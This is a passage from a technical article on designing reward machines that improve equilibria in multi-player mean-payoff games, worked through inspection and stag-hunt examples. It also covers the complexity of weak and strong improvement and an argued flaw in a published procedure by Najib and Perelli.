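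The designer could instead pay the firm directly, giving it 1 for each compliant round, or 2 if the round is every $k$-th in a row. The firm could then guarantee itself $2 + 1/k$ by complying, which is more than the 2 it gets from cheating unseen. Every equilibrium would again be worth $3 - 1/k$. The two methods cost the same only because the inspector's gain from idling equals the firm's gain from cheating unseen. If idling were worth less to the inspector, it would be cheaper to pay the inspector.

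### A stag hunt that one payment cannot fix

In the stag hunt, a standard coordination game, two hunters each choose between stag and hare in every round. If both choose stag, each earns 2. A hunter who chooses hare earns 1 regardless of what the other does, and one who hunts stag alone earns 0. Suppose the designer receives 4 when both hunt stag and 0 otherwise, and that the game state again records the last pair of moves.

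Each hunter has a punishment value of 1, because it can guarantee itself 1 by hunting hare, and the other hunter can keep it from earning more by hunting hare too. Without payments, it is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag forever, which is worth 4 to the designer, and also for both to hunt hare forever, which is worth 0. The designer would like to eliminate the hare equilibrium.

It seems natural to pay one hunter enough to make hunting stag attractive even alone, and to let the other follow. The table below shows the game when one hunter is paid 2 for each stag hunt, successful or not. Each cell lists the paid hunter's earnings first.

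| Paid hunter | Unpaid hunter | Without payment | With payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 2, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Stag | Hare | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Hare | Stag | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Hare | Hare | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Paying one hunter would work if the two met only once. The paid hunter would choose stag whatever the other did, and the unpaid hunter would then do best by choosing stag too, which yields a payoff of 2 instead of 1.

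Paying one hunter fails in the infinite game. Suppose the paid hunter hunts stag alone forever while the unpaid hunter hunts hare. The paid hunter averages 2, which is the most it can get while the other hunts hare. The unpaid hunter averages 1, its punishment value, so this play passes the equilibrium test. The paid hunter sustains it by threatening to hunt hare forever if the other ever joins the stag hunt. If the unpaid hunter believes this threat, joining gains it 1 in a single round and nothing in the long run. The designer pays 2 per round and receives nothing, so the worst equilibrium value falls from 0 to −2.

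No machine that pays only one hunter can achieve a strong improvement in this game, whatever its budget or number of states. Suppose the unpaid hunter always hunts hare, and the paid hunter uses the strategy that earns it the most against constant hare but switches permanently to hare if the unpaid hunter ever hunts stag. The paid hunter cannot gain by changing its strategy, because it is already making its best reply and the unpaid hunter will keep hunting hare. The unpaid hunter cannot gain by hunting stag, because the paid hunter would then hunt hare forever. These strategies form an equilibrium in which nobody ever catches a stag, so the designer's worst equilibrium is worth at most 0.

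In both the inspection game and the stag hunt, the desired response to the paid player's new behaviour is also the most profitable one for the unpaid player. A firm that cheats under constant inspection gets 0, which is below its punishment value of 1, so no threat can keep it cheating. But a hunter that keeps hunting hare gets 1, which is exactly its punishment value, so a threat can keep it doing so. A one-player machine therefore works only if the unwanted response pays the unpaid player less than its punishment value, even when the desired response pays more.

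To eliminate every equilibrium that lacks joint hunting, the machine must therefore pay both hunters. For example, if each received 2 per stag hunt, each could guarantee itself an average of 2, and neither would settle for hunting hare forever for 1 each time.

### Credible and non-credible threats

The paid hunter's threat in the stag hunt is not very credible. If the unpaid hunter joined in, the paid hunter would earn 4 per round, and carrying out the threat would reduce this to 1. The punishment-value test ignores this loss because it assumes that the others will punish a player however much they lose by doing so.

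Brice illustrates the problem with the example of a car park whose only entrance is too narrow for two cars to pass. Suppose the drivers follow a rule about who goes first, and if anyone breaks it, all the other cars stop forever. Nobody gains by breaking the rule, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the other drivers also want to reach their destinations, so they would not really carry out this threat. *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (2026) cites such non-credible threats as the reason for studying a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium.

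A subgame is what remains of a game after some finite course of play. Strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they are a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those reached only if someone deviates from the plan. Carrying out a punishment must therefore be in the punishers' interest when the time comes. The paid hunter's threat fails this requirement because, once the other hunter has joined in, hunting hare forever is never a best reply, whatever the other does. Subgame-perfect equilibrium is the natural refinement here because it rules out such threats.

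The effect of paying one player also depends on the equilibrium concept. In a Nash equilibrium, paying player 1 doesn't change the other players' equilibrium conditions, because player 1 can still punish them just as severely. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 1 must also be willing to punish them, and payments can make it more or less willing. Brice captures this for turn-taking games with a "negotiation function", which starts from the ordinary punishment values and recomputes what each player can secure if the punishers accept only plans that meet their own requirements. In the games he treats, a play is a subgame-perfect outcome exactly when it meets a set of requirements that this recalculation leaves unchanged.

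In one of Brice's examples, this takes only two rounds. The first player can stay at $a$ or move to $b$, where the second player can stay or move to $c$. Both players get 1 if they reach $c$ and 0 otherwise. The first player's punishment value at $a$ is 0, because the second could refuse to leave $b$. Staying at $a$ forever is therefore a Nash outcome. But the second player would not refuse, because it gets 1 by moving to $c$. The first player's requirement therefore rises to 1, and staying at $a$ no longer meets it.

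In the stag hunt, however, requiring credible threats does not solve the designer's problem, because the hunters can replace the permanent punishment with a temporary one. As before, the paid hunter hunts stag and the unpaid hunter hunts hare. If the unpaid hunter also hunts stag, the paid hunter switches to hare until the unpaid hunter has hunted stag alone for one round. They then return to the original plan.

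No hunter can gain by departing from the plan at any point. The unpaid hunter earns 2 when it joins in and 0 when it makes amends, which averages to the 1 it would have had anyway. If it refuses to make amends, it gets 1 per round from hare. The paid hunter earns less while it punishes, but the plan has the other make amends immediately, so the punishment lasts one round and does not affect the paid hunter's average. If it hunted stag in that round instead of punishing, it would gain only once, because the unpaid hunter then goes back to hare either way. The strategies are therefore subgame-perfect, and the designer still gets −2.

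This is an instance of an older result on repeated games, in which the players face the same choices and payoffs in every round. Aumann and Shapley, and separately Rubinstein, proved it for players who do not discount the future, as Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) describe in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If every player gets more than its punishment value, credible threats can sustain the outcome. The players punish a deviator just long enough to cancel its gain, and anyone who does not join in becomes the next target. With long-run average payoffs, the result also covers limiting cases such as this one, where both hunters get exactly their punishment values.

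Discounting removes that limiting case but little else. A hunter who values early rewards even slightly more would rather join in once for 2 and then return to hare for at least 1 per round than get 1 in every round. Hunting hare forever beside a stag hunter is then not even a Nash equilibrium. But suppose the unpaid hunter joins in one round out of ten. The paid hunter averages 2.2 and the unpaid hunter 1.1, both above their punishment values. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that in two-player repeated games, credible threats can sustain any such payoffs if the players are patient enough and can coordinate through a public random signal. In this example, the designer would receive 0.4 per round and pay 2, for a value of −1.6. In *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) also give conditions under which Nash and perfect equilibria allow exactly the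 same payoffs once players are sufficiently patient.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium has another drawback as a basis for guarantees. Brice notes that some mean-payoff games have Nash equilibria but no subgame-perfect equilibria. He therefore also studies an approximate version, in which no player can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy, whatever has happened in the game so far.

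A designer can also make a threat credible by paying a player only if the threat has to be carried out. In the inspection game, suppose the machine pays nothing until the firm first cheats, and then switches to the scheme with blocks of $k$ inspections. This takes one extra state. If the firm never cheats, the inspector idles and the designer gets the full 4. If the firm does cheat, it is in the inspector's interest to inspect from then on, so the threat is credible. The worst equilibrium value is still $3 - 1/k$, but the best is back at 4.

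This scheme depends on the firm's patience. Complying earns the firm 1 whether or not anyone inspects it, so cheating once earns it an extra 1 without lowering its later payoffs. A firm that cares only about its long-run average payoff is indifferent, but one that discounts future payoffs at all would cheat once, and the designer would end up paying for inspections forever.

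## Computing a reward machine for the best equilibrium

There are infinitely many reward machines, so a computer cannot find a good one by trying them all. Najib and Perelli instead treat the designer as one more player, whose moves are payments. A reward machine then becomes a strategy in a finite game, and existing algorithms for equilibria can search for it together with the other players' strategies.

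### The designer as player 0

Najib and Perelli call the enlarged game the auxiliary game. For a game with players 1 to $n$ and a budget $\beta$, the auxiliary game has the following parts.

- **Players.** The designer joins the original players as player 0.
- **Moves.** Players 1 to $n$ have the same actions as before. Player 0 chooses a payment vector $v = (v_1, \dots, v_n)$ of natural numbers whose total is at most $\beta$.
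- **States.** A state is a pair $(s, v)$ of a game state and the last payment vector. Play starts with a payment of 0 to everyone.
- **Transitions.** If the players choose $\vec{a}$ and player 0 chooses $v'$, the state changes from $(s, v)$ to $(\mathrm{tr}(s, \vec{a}), v')$.
- **Weights.** In state $(s, v)$, player $i$ earns $w_i(s) + v_i$ and player 0 earns $w_g(s) - \sum_i v_i$.

Weights in these games depend only on the state, so the state has to record the last payment. Payments therefore arrive one step later than in the product game. After $k$ steps, this delay changes a player's total by at most $\beta$ and the player's average by at most $\beta/k$, which tends to 0.

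Strategies are also finite-state machines, so we can turn a reward machine into a strategy for player 0 by keeping its states and rules and ignoring the recorded payments. To turn a strategy into a reward machine, we also have to store player 0's last payment in the machine, because the strategy may depend on that payment and the original game does not record it. A strategy with three internal states and six possible payment vectors becomes a machine with at most 18 states.

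The other players' strategies also carry over, because these players can keep track of the machine's state in both games.

Najib and Perelli prove that these translations preserve payoffs, so the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the product game exactly when, combined with the machine's strategy, they form a 0-fixed equilibrium of the auxiliary game. In a 0-fixed equilibrium, players 1 to $n$ cannot gain by deviating, though player 0 may be able to. The designer installs the machine before play begins, and it keeps giving rewards even if the designer would later prefer to stop. If the players reach a state they cannot leave and the machine rewards them there forever, player 0 would gain by stopping the rewards, so an ordinary equilibrium condition would wrongly rule this machine out.

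For weak improvement, the designer wants the machine whose best equilibrium is worth the most. The choice of machine and the choice of equilibrium both maximise the designer's payoff, so a single search can make them together:

$$\sup_{\mathcal{M}} \mathrm{bestNE}(\mathcal{G} \dagger \mathcal{M}) = \sup_{(\sigma_0, \sigma)} \mathrm{pay}_0(\sigma_0, \sigma),$$

where $(\sigma_0, \sigma)$ ranges over the 0-fixed equilibria of the auxiliary game. Strong improvement does not reduce to a single maximisation in this way, because it combines the best machine with the worst equilibrium.

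### Counting the payments

The auxiliary game has one copy of each original state for every payment vector. With $n$ players and a budget of $b$, the number of vectors is

$$\binom{n+b}{b}.$$

This is the number of ways to divide $b$ units among $n + 1$ recipients, where the extra recipient stands for money that the designer keeps. If the machine pays only one designated player, there are just $b + 1$ possible payments.

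| Players | Budget | Vectors when paying anyone | Vectors when paying one player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 3,003 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 184,756 | 11 |

For a fixed budget $b$, the number of vectors grows polynomially with the number of players $n$, roughly like $n^b$. If the budget grows with the number of players, the number of vectors grows exponentially. When $b = n$, for example, each extra player nearly quadruples it.

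Large budgets cause a problem even when the machine pays only one player, because running time is measured against the length of the input, and the number of possible payments grows exponentially with the number of digits in the budget. A budget of 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write but allows 1,000,001 different payments. Najib and Perelli therefore treat the budget as fixed when they state their polynomial bounds.

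### The equilibrium threshold problem

The search uses a subroutine for the equilibrium threshold problem, which is to decide, given a lower limit $x_i$ and an upper limit $y_i$ on each player's payoff, whether there is a Nash equilibrium in which every payoff lies within its limits. Ummels and Wojtczak prove that this problem is NP-complete for deterministic strategies. Their procedure guesses some information and checks it in polynomial time.

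1. For each player $i$, guess a punishment plan, which fixes one action for each of the other players in every state. Compute the highest average that player $i$ can still obtain from each state.
2. For each player $i$, guess a target payoff $z_i$. The only candidates are $x_i$ and those numbers from step 1 that are at least $x_i$.
3. Build a graph of safe transitions. A transition from $s$ to $t$ is safe if some joint action produces it and no player $i$, by changing only its own action, could reach a state from which it can get more than $z_i$.
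4. Check whether the graph contains an infinite path on which every player's payoff is between $z_i$ and $y_i$.

A poor guess in step 1 cannot produce a false "yes" because an ineffective punishment plan only makes deviating look more attractive, which removes transitions from the graph. A short list of targets is enough in step 2 because the graph changes only when a target passes one of the punishment values.

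Step 4 is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that polynomial algorithms can solve. Its variables $f_e$ are the shares of time that the path spends on each transition $e$. They must be non-negative and add up to 1, and the path must enter each state as often as it leaves. When only lower limits matter, as in the search for the best equilibrium, the conditions on payoffs are simply

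$$\sum_e f_e\, w_i(e) \geq z_i \quad \text{for every player } i,$$

where $w_i(e)$ is player $i$'s weight in the state that $e$ leaves. Najib and Perelli add one more linear condition to keep the designer's payoff within a chosen range. In the auxiliary game, player 0 helps to punish the others but needs no target of its own.

When Ummels and Wojtczak wrote, no polynomial algorithm for punishment values was known, which is why step 1 guesses them. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) solves two-player games in which the players take turns and have opposite interests, provided the number of random states is fixed. The games that define punishment values have no random states, so a computer can calculate these values exactly in polynomial time, leaving only the targets to guess. With $|S|$ states and $n$ players there are at most $(|S| + 1)^n$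 combinations of targets, so for a fixed number of players a computer can try them all in polynomial time. The threshold problem is therefore in P for any fixed number of players, a case Ummels and Wojtczak left open.

### Why many players make the problem hard

Ummels and Wojtczak prove NP-hardness by turning a logical formula into a game. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "X or Y" and "not X or not Y", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. The game has one player for each variable and a traveller, who visits the clauses in a circuit forever and picks one item from each.

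Player X earns 0 in states where the traveller has just picked "X" and 1 in all other states. Whenever the traveller picks "not X", player X may end the journey. If it does, from then on every variable player earns 1 per step and the traveller, who was earning 1 per step, earns 0.

Suppose the traveller always picks "X" from the first clause and "not Y" from the second. A circuit has four steps, two at clauses and two at picked items, so player X averages 3/4. Player X would like to end the journey but never gets the chance. Player Y gets the chance but has no reason to take it, because it already earns 1. The journey is therefore stable, and it corresponds to making X true and Y false. If the traveller instead picked "X" and "not X", player X would still average 3/4 but would end the journey to earn 1. An equilibrium in which the journey never ends exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

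The punishment values in this game are easy to compute, but it is hard to decide which players will have to accept less than 1, because $n$ variables allow $2^n$ combinations.

### Limits of the threshold procedure

The procedure allows strategies with unlimited memory, whereas Najib and Perelli allow only finite memory. This can matter in borderline cases. Suppose two players can stay at $l$, where player 1 earns 2 per step and player 2 earns nothing, or at $r$, where the earnings are reversed. Moving between them takes a step in which neither player earns anything, and each player can leave at any time for a job that pays 1 per step.

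With finite memory, any play that keeps visiting both places settles into a cycle that includes some moving. The players' averages then add up to less than 2, so at least one player would rather leave. With unlimited memory, the players can make their stays longer and longer, so the share of time spent moving approaches zero and both average exactly 1. The procedure accepts this play, so it can overstate the best value that finite-memory players can reach. In the auxiliary game, the designer can usually close such a gap with a small payment if some budget remains.

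The threshold problem becomes much harder if players see only a shared signal instead of each other's actions. *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring* (2017) proves that it is then at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. With randomised strategies, no algorithm solves it even for stopping games, in which play is certain to end. However, *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (2026) shows that an approximate version is decidable for those games.

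### Finding the best value by binary search

The threshold subroutine returns only "yes" or "no", so Najib and Perelli use binary search to approximate the best value. They start with an interval that must contain it and check whether some equilibrium has a value in the upper half. If so, they keep the upper half, and otherwise the lower half. They repeat this until the interval is narrower than the chosen precision $\varepsilon$. An exact search might never end, because the best value may be a limit that no finite-memory strategies reach.

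For example, in a variant of the inspection game, the players' weights are as before, but the designer receives 4 when the inspector inspects and the firm complies, and 0 otherwise. Without payments, the inspector still idles in every round of the cycle, so the best value is 0.

With a payment of 1 per inspection, inspecting and complying in every round becomes an equilibrium. Both players average 1, which is their punishment value, and the designer receives $4 - 1 = 3$. No machine can give the designer more. If inspected compliance takes up a share $q$ of the rounds, the inspector can earn at most $1 - q$ from idling, so payments must supply at least $q$ to bring its average up to 1. The designer therefore receives at most $4q - q = 3q$, which cannot exceed 3.

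Let the budget be 2 and the precision 0.5. The designer's payoff in the auxiliary game is at most 4 and at least −2, which it gets when it pays the whole budget and receives nothing.

| Call | Interval | Midpoint | Equilibrium in the upper half? | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 to 4 | 1 | Yes | 1 to 4 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 2.5 | Yes | 2.5 to 4 |
| 3 | 2.5 to 4 | 3.25 | No | 2.5 to 3.25 |
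| 4 | 2.5 to 3.25 | 2.875 | Yes | 2.875 to 3.25 |

The last interval is 0.375 wide, so the search stops and returns its lower end, 2.875, which some equilibrium is known to reach. Each call halves the interval, so a precision of 0.001 would take only 13 calls.

To decide whether a weak improvement is possible, the designer runs the same search on the original game and compares the results. This search starts with the interval from 0 to 4, gets "no" at 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and returns 0. The estimated improvement is therefore 2.875. The comparison correctly gives "yes" for a threshold of 2, but wrongly gives "no" for a threshold of 2.9, since the true improvement is 3. Such errors can occur only when the true improvement is within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold.

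### What the best machine has to pay

The punishment-value test also gives a direct description of the best value, which Najib and Perelli do not use. For a play $\pi$, let $h_i(\pi)$ be the highest punishment value that player $i$ could reach by deviating at some point. In the auxiliary game, player 0 can punish a deviator by paying it nothing, so $h_i(\pi)$ is the same as in the original game. The designer can therefore stabilise the play by topping up each player's average to $h_i(\pi)$, at a cost of

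$$\mathrm{cost}(\pi) = \sum_i \max\big(0,\; h_i(\pi) - \mathrm{pay}_i(\pi)\big).$$

Except in the borderline cases involving finite memory, the best value is the supremum of $\mathrm{pay}_g(\pi) - \mathrm{cost}(\pi)$ over all plays $\pi$ whose cost is at most $\beta$.

In the inspection variant, if the firm always complies and the inspector always inspects, the inspector's payoff is 1 below what would keep it from deviating, while the firm has no shortfall. The value is therefore $4 - 1 = 3$. In the delivery example, the robot can never gain by deviating, so the cost of every play is 0 and no machine can raise the best value. A weak improvement is possible only if the designer prefers some unstable play and stabilising it costs less than it adds to the designer's payoff.

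This description also makes the payment vectors unnecessary for weak improvement. The average payment to each player $i$ can be a variable $p_i \geq 0$ in the linear programme, with the condition $\sum_i p_i \leq \beta$. The budget is then only a number in one inequality, so a budget of a million is no harder to handle than a budget of 1. For a fixed number of players, a computer can then find the best value in polynomial time.

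### How hard weak improvement is

Najib and Perelli show that computing the approximate best value with any number of players is $\mathrm{FP}^{\mathrm{NP}}$-complete. This class is the counterpart of $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}}$ for problems that ask for an output other than "yes" or "no", such as a number. The problem is in this class because binary search solves it with polynomially many calls to an NP oracle.

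The hardness proof uses the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the cheapest tour that visits every city once. The game has one player for each of the $m$ cities. A player earns $m$ when the play is in its city and 0 elsewhere, and any player can stop the journey, after which everyone earns 1 forever. In equilibrium, each player must therefore average at least 1, so the play must spend exactly $1/m$ of its time in each city. The designer's weights are $-m$ times the cost of each trip, so a tour is worth minus its total cost to the designer.

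This argument has a gap, because a play can visit all cities equally often without following a tour. With four cities, the walk $a, b, a, d, c, d, c, b$ visits each of them twice before it repeats. Suppose a trip between $a$ and $b$ or between $c$ and $d$ costs 1, and every other trip costs 10. The cheapest tour costs 22. The walk costs 26 for eight steps, or 13 for every four, so the designer prefers it. If the walk goes back and forth within each pair for longer before switching, its cost for every four steps approaches 4. The game therefore yields the cheapest set of loops that covers all the cities, which polynomial-time algorithms can find.

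The theorem still holds, because the traveller game of Ummels and Wojtczak can replace the tour. Number the variables from 1 to $n$ and add a clause "X or not X" for each variable X. Let the designer earn $2^{n-i}$ times the length of the circuit when the traveller picks variable $i$ from its added clause, −1 after the journey ends, and 0 everywhere else. If the formula is satisfiable, the designer's best value is the largest satisfying assignment, read as a binary number. Finding that number is a standard $\mathrm{FP}^{\mathrm{NP}}$-complete problem. With a budget of 0, the auxiliary game is the same as the original, so the result applies to both.

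Deciding whether a machine can raise the best value by more than a given threshold is in $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}}$ if approximate values are enough. The algorithm builds the auxiliary game, computes two approximate values and compares them. Najib and Perelli also state that the problem is coNP-hard. Their proof has the same gap, since it relies on a path that visits every vertex exactly once, but its main idea also works with the traveller game.

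Let the designer earn 2 in every state of the circuit. If a variable player ends the journey, two new players, A and B, play one round of matching pennies. The play then stays forever in one of two final states, where the winner earns 1 per step and the loser 0. The designer earns 2 if B won and 0 if A won. The budget is 1 and the threshold is 1/2.

- If the formula is satisfiable, some equilibrium stays on the circuit and is worth 2. This is the designer's highest weight, so no machine can improve on it.
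- If the formula is unsatisfiable, the game has no equilibrium. No stable play stays on the circuit, and after the journey ends, the loser at matching pennies would always rather switch. The best value is then the designer's lowest weight, 0, by convention. A machine that pays A 1 per step when B has won makes A indifferent, which creates an equilibrium worth $2 - 1 = 1$.

The traveller cannot avoid this outcome, because every unsatisfiable formula has a clause containing only negated variables. A weak improvement is therefore possible exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Recognising unsatisfiable formulas is coNP-complete, so the problem is coNP-hard, with an upper bound of $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}}$.

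### Reading off the machine

Once the search has found a high enough value, the designer still needs the machine itself. An NP oracle only answers "yes" or "no", but the designer can recover a full solution by fixing one guess at a time and checking whether an equilibrium still exists. The solution includes a strategy for player 0, which the translation turns into a reward machine. (At this step the paper prints worstNE for both kinds of improvement, but a weak improvement needs bestNE.)

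In the inspection variant, suppose play starts in the state for inspected compliance. Player 0 pays the inspector 1 per round while both players follow the plan, and stops permanently if either deviates. The machine is as follows.

| Machine state | Last pair of moves | Next machine state | Payment to inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| On plan | Inspected, complied | On plan | 1 |
| On plan | Anything else | Stopped | 0 |
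| Stopped | Anything | Stopped | 0 |

Machines for other games can be much larger than the numbers that describe them. For example, an average payment of 1/1,000 may require a machine that counts to about 1,000. Deciding whether a machine exists can therefore take much less work than writing one down.

The machine in the table makes an equilibrium worth 3 to the designer possible, but it does not make the players choose it. If the firm always cheats and the inspector always idles, the inspector earns 1 and the firm earns 2. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is also an equilibrium. It is worth 0 to the designer, as it was before the designer added the machine.

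## Guaranteeing an improvement in every equilibrium

A designer who cannot choose which equilibrium the players reach may want a machine that makes all of them good. This is strong improvement. It requires a machine $\mathcal{M}$ within the budget such that

$$\mathrm{worstNE}(\mathcal{G} \dagger \mathcal{M}) - \mathrm{worstNE}(\mathcal{G}) > \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the threshold.

### One machine for every equilibrium

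The best guarantee the designer can obtain is

$$\sup_{\mathcal{M}} \; \inf_{\sigma \in \mathrm{NE}(\mathcal{G} \dagger \mathcal{M})} \mathrm{pay}_g(\sigma).$$

After the designer commits to a machine, the players settle on an equilibrium, and the designer has to assume that it is the least favourable one. The single search used for weak improvement therefore does not work here, because the designer must not only find one good equilibrium but also rule out every bad one.

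Requiring every equilibrium to be good, rather than just one, makes a closely related problem harder. *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2019) studies memoryless subsidies for a designer who wants the play to satisfy a logical formula. The weak version of the problem asks for a subsidy under which some equilibrium satisfies the formula. The strong version asks for one under which an equilibrium exists and every equilibrium satisfies the formula. For a simple class of formulas about what happens infinitely often, the weak version is NP-complete and the strong version is $\Sigma_2^{\mathrm{P}}$-complete. Problems in $\Sigma_2^{\mathrm{P}}$ have the form "is there an $x$ such that, for every $y$, a given condition holds?", where $x$ and $y$ are short and the condition is easy to check. This class contains $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}}$, and most complexity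 theorists believe it is larger.

### The published procedure

Najib and Perelli state that strong improvement is in $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}}$ when approximate values are enough, just like weak improvement. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Build the auxiliary game, in which the designer is player 0.
2. Use binary search to approximate the worst equilibrium value of the original game and the worst 0-fixed equilibrium value of the auxiliary game.
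3. Answer "yes" if the auxiliary game's value exceeds the original game's value by more than $\Delta$, and "no" otherwise.

The error is in step 2. A 0-fixed equilibrium of the auxiliary game consists of a machine and an equilibrium of the game with that machine attached. Taking the lowest value over all such pairs minimises over machines as well as equilibria, so the procedure evaluates the worst machine instead of the best one. One of the available machines, $\mathcal{M}_0$, never pays anything and leaves the game as it was. If the original game has an equilibrium, it follows that

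$$\inf_{\mathcal{M}} \mathrm{worstNE}(\mathcal{G} \dagger \mathcal{M}) \;\leq\; \mathrm{worstNE}(\mathcal{G} \dagger \mathcal{M}_0) \;=\; \mathrm{worstNE}(\mathcal{G}).$$

The computed improvement is therefore never positive, apart from a rounding error smaller than the precision $\varepsilon$, so the answer is "no" for any threshold of at least $\varepsilon$.

In the inspection game, for example, the worst equilibrium is worth 0 without payments. Paying the inspector 2 per inspection raises this to 2, so the answer for a threshold of 1 should be "yes". But a budget of 2 also allows a machine that pays the inspector 2 in every round regardless of what happens. The inspector then idles, the firm cheats, and the designer gets −2. With a precision of 0.5, the binary search returns 0.25 for the original game and −1.625 for the auxiliary game. The computed improvement is −1.875, so the computed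 answer is "no".

The procedure also fails on Najib and Perelli's delivery example, where the correct answer is "yes". The auxiliary game includes a machine that gives the robot a reward of 1 at every step while the robot goes back and forth between $t$ and the corridor under repair. This behaviour is worth −1 to the designer, so the procedure again returns "no".

Their method for constructing the machine has the same flaw, since it looks for a strategy of player 0 that attains the auxiliary game's worst value. In the inspection game, this strategy is the machine that pays 2 unconditionally.

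This finding comes from a new check and has not been published. Najib and Perelli give the same procedure in the conference proceedings and the longer online version, and a search found no correction.

### Which results survive

The error does not affect the translation between machines and strategies, the results on weak improvement, or the machines in the examples. Binary search still finds the worst equilibrium value of any single game, including the product of a game with a given machine, but it needs one extra call at the start to check that an equilibrium exists. Without that call, the printed search returns the designer's highest weight for a game with no equilibrium, when by convention it should return the lowest.

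A designer can therefore test any proposed machine in polynomial time with an NP oracle. If the number of machine states has a fixed limit, the search for a machine is in $\Sigma_2^{\mathrm{P}}$, because one can guess the machine's table and then check that an equilibrium exists and that none is worth too little. Without a limit, a computer can test all machines in order of size. It will eventually find a suitable machine if one exists, and otherwise it will search forever. A general bound on how large a machine the designer might need is still missing.

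Najib and Perelli also give a proof that strong improvement is NP-hard, but it fails as printed. The proof reuses the game from their travelling salesman proof, with the $m$ vertices of a graph in place of the cities. A vertex player earns $m$ when the walk is at its vertex. Any vertex player can end the walk, after which each of them earns 1 per step. The designer earns $m$ per step during the walk and 0 afterwards.

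As in the proof for weak improvement, two more players, A and B, choose coins once the walk ends, and their choices determine the final state. But here they earn nothing in either final state without payments, so ending the walk is an equilibrium worth 0 to the designer. A machine can remove this equilibrium by paying A in one state and B in the other, which turns the choice into matching pennies. This is meant to show that an equilibrium then remains only if some path visits every vertex exactly once.

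A star with a hub and three leaves has no such path. If the walk repeats hub, first leaf, hub, second leaf, the hub's player averages 2 and the players of the two visited leaves average 1 each. The third leaf's player gets nothing and would end the walk, but the machine can make staying equally good by paying that player 1 per step during the walk. Every equilibrium is then worth $4 - 1 = 3$ to the designer, so the correct answer is "yes" and the star is a counterexample.

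The theorem itself is true, and can be proved by modifying the traveller game of Ummels and Wojtczak. Adding a clause "not Z", where Z is a new variable, gives player Z a chance to end the journey on every circuit. The designer earns 1 per step on the circuit and 0 afterwards, A and B choose their coins once the journey ends, and the budget is 1. Without payments, player Z earns 1 per step whether or not it ends the journey, so it may do so at its first chance, and the worst equilibrium is worth 0. With $m$ clauses, a circuit takes $2m$ steps.

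- If the formula is satisfiable, the machine can pay A or B after the journey ends and nobody before that. Only journeys that never end are then stable, and all of them are worth 1.
- If the formula is unsatisfiable, every circuit includes both "X" and "not X" for some variable X. To keep player X from ending the journey, the machine must make up the 1 that X loses whenever the traveller picks "X". This costs at least $1/(2m)$ per step on average, so no machine can guarantee more than $1 - 1/(2m)$.

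A threshold of $1 - 1/(4m)$ separates the two cases, so strong improvement is NP-hard.

### Rational synthesis

Strong improvement belongs to a wider family of problems called rational synthesis, in which a leader commits to a strategy and the other players, called followers, respond with an equilibrium among themselves. In the cooperative version, the leader needs only one of the possible equilibria to be good, while in the non-cooperative version all of them must be. Weak improvement corresponds to the cooperative version and strong improvement to the non-cooperative one, with payments as the leader's moves.

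The non-cooperative problem can be far harder than the cooperative one. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (2026) considers players whose preferences a finite automaton can decide by reading two plays side by side. For such preferences, the cooperative problem can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but no algorithm solves the non-cooperative problem, even with a single follower. Mean-payoff preferences generally can't be decided by such an automaton, so the result does not settle the question for reward machines.

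With mean payoffs and one follower, the problem is solvable. Filiot, Gentilini and Raskin (2020), in *The Adversarial Stackelberg Value in Quantitative Games*, define the leader's adversarial Stackelberg value as the most it can secure by announcing a strategy when the follower may choose any best response. They show how to compute this value and prove that comparing it with a threshold is in NP. As in the delivery example, the leader cannot always attain the value, but it can get as close as it likes. When the players discount future rewards instead, Filiot and colleagues connect the problem to the target discounted-sum problem, which is unsolved.

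Much less is known about games with several followers. Brice lists as an open problem whether any algorithm can solve rational synthesis in mean-payoff games with arbitrarily many followers. The question remains open even if the leader must use finite memory, as a reward machine does.

### A designer who only pays

Brice's leader may move the game from one state to another, whereas an equilibrium designer can only pay players. This restriction makes an important case easier, because the designer can use payments to protect players from each other and can also pay them to punish. The argument below is a deduction from the punishment-value test, not a published theorem.

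In the stag hunt, suppose the designer promises 2 to any hunter who hunts stag alone, and nothing otherwise.

| First hunter | Second hunter | Without payment | With payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag | Hare | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Hare | Stag | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Hare | Hare | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A hunter who always hunts stag now earns 2 per round whatever the other does. Nobody can earn more than 2, and a round of hare earns only 1, so both hunters hunt stag in every round of the cycle. Every equilibrium is now worth 4 to the designer, whereas the worst was previously worth 0. The designer pays nothing in the long run because nobody keeps hunting stag alone.

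A similar scheme improves on the earlier results for the inspection game. When the machine began paying the inspector only after the firm first cheated, the worst equilibrium was worth $3 - 1/k$, because cheating once cost the firm nothing in the long run. Now let the machine also pay the firm 1 in every $k$-th round, but only until it first cheats. A firm that never cheats averages $1 + 1/k$. After it cheats, the inspector inspects in every round of the cycle, so the firm can average at most 1. The firm therefore never cheats in any equilibrium, the inspector idles, and every equilibrium is worth $4 - 1/k$. (An impatient firm would need a larger bonus.)

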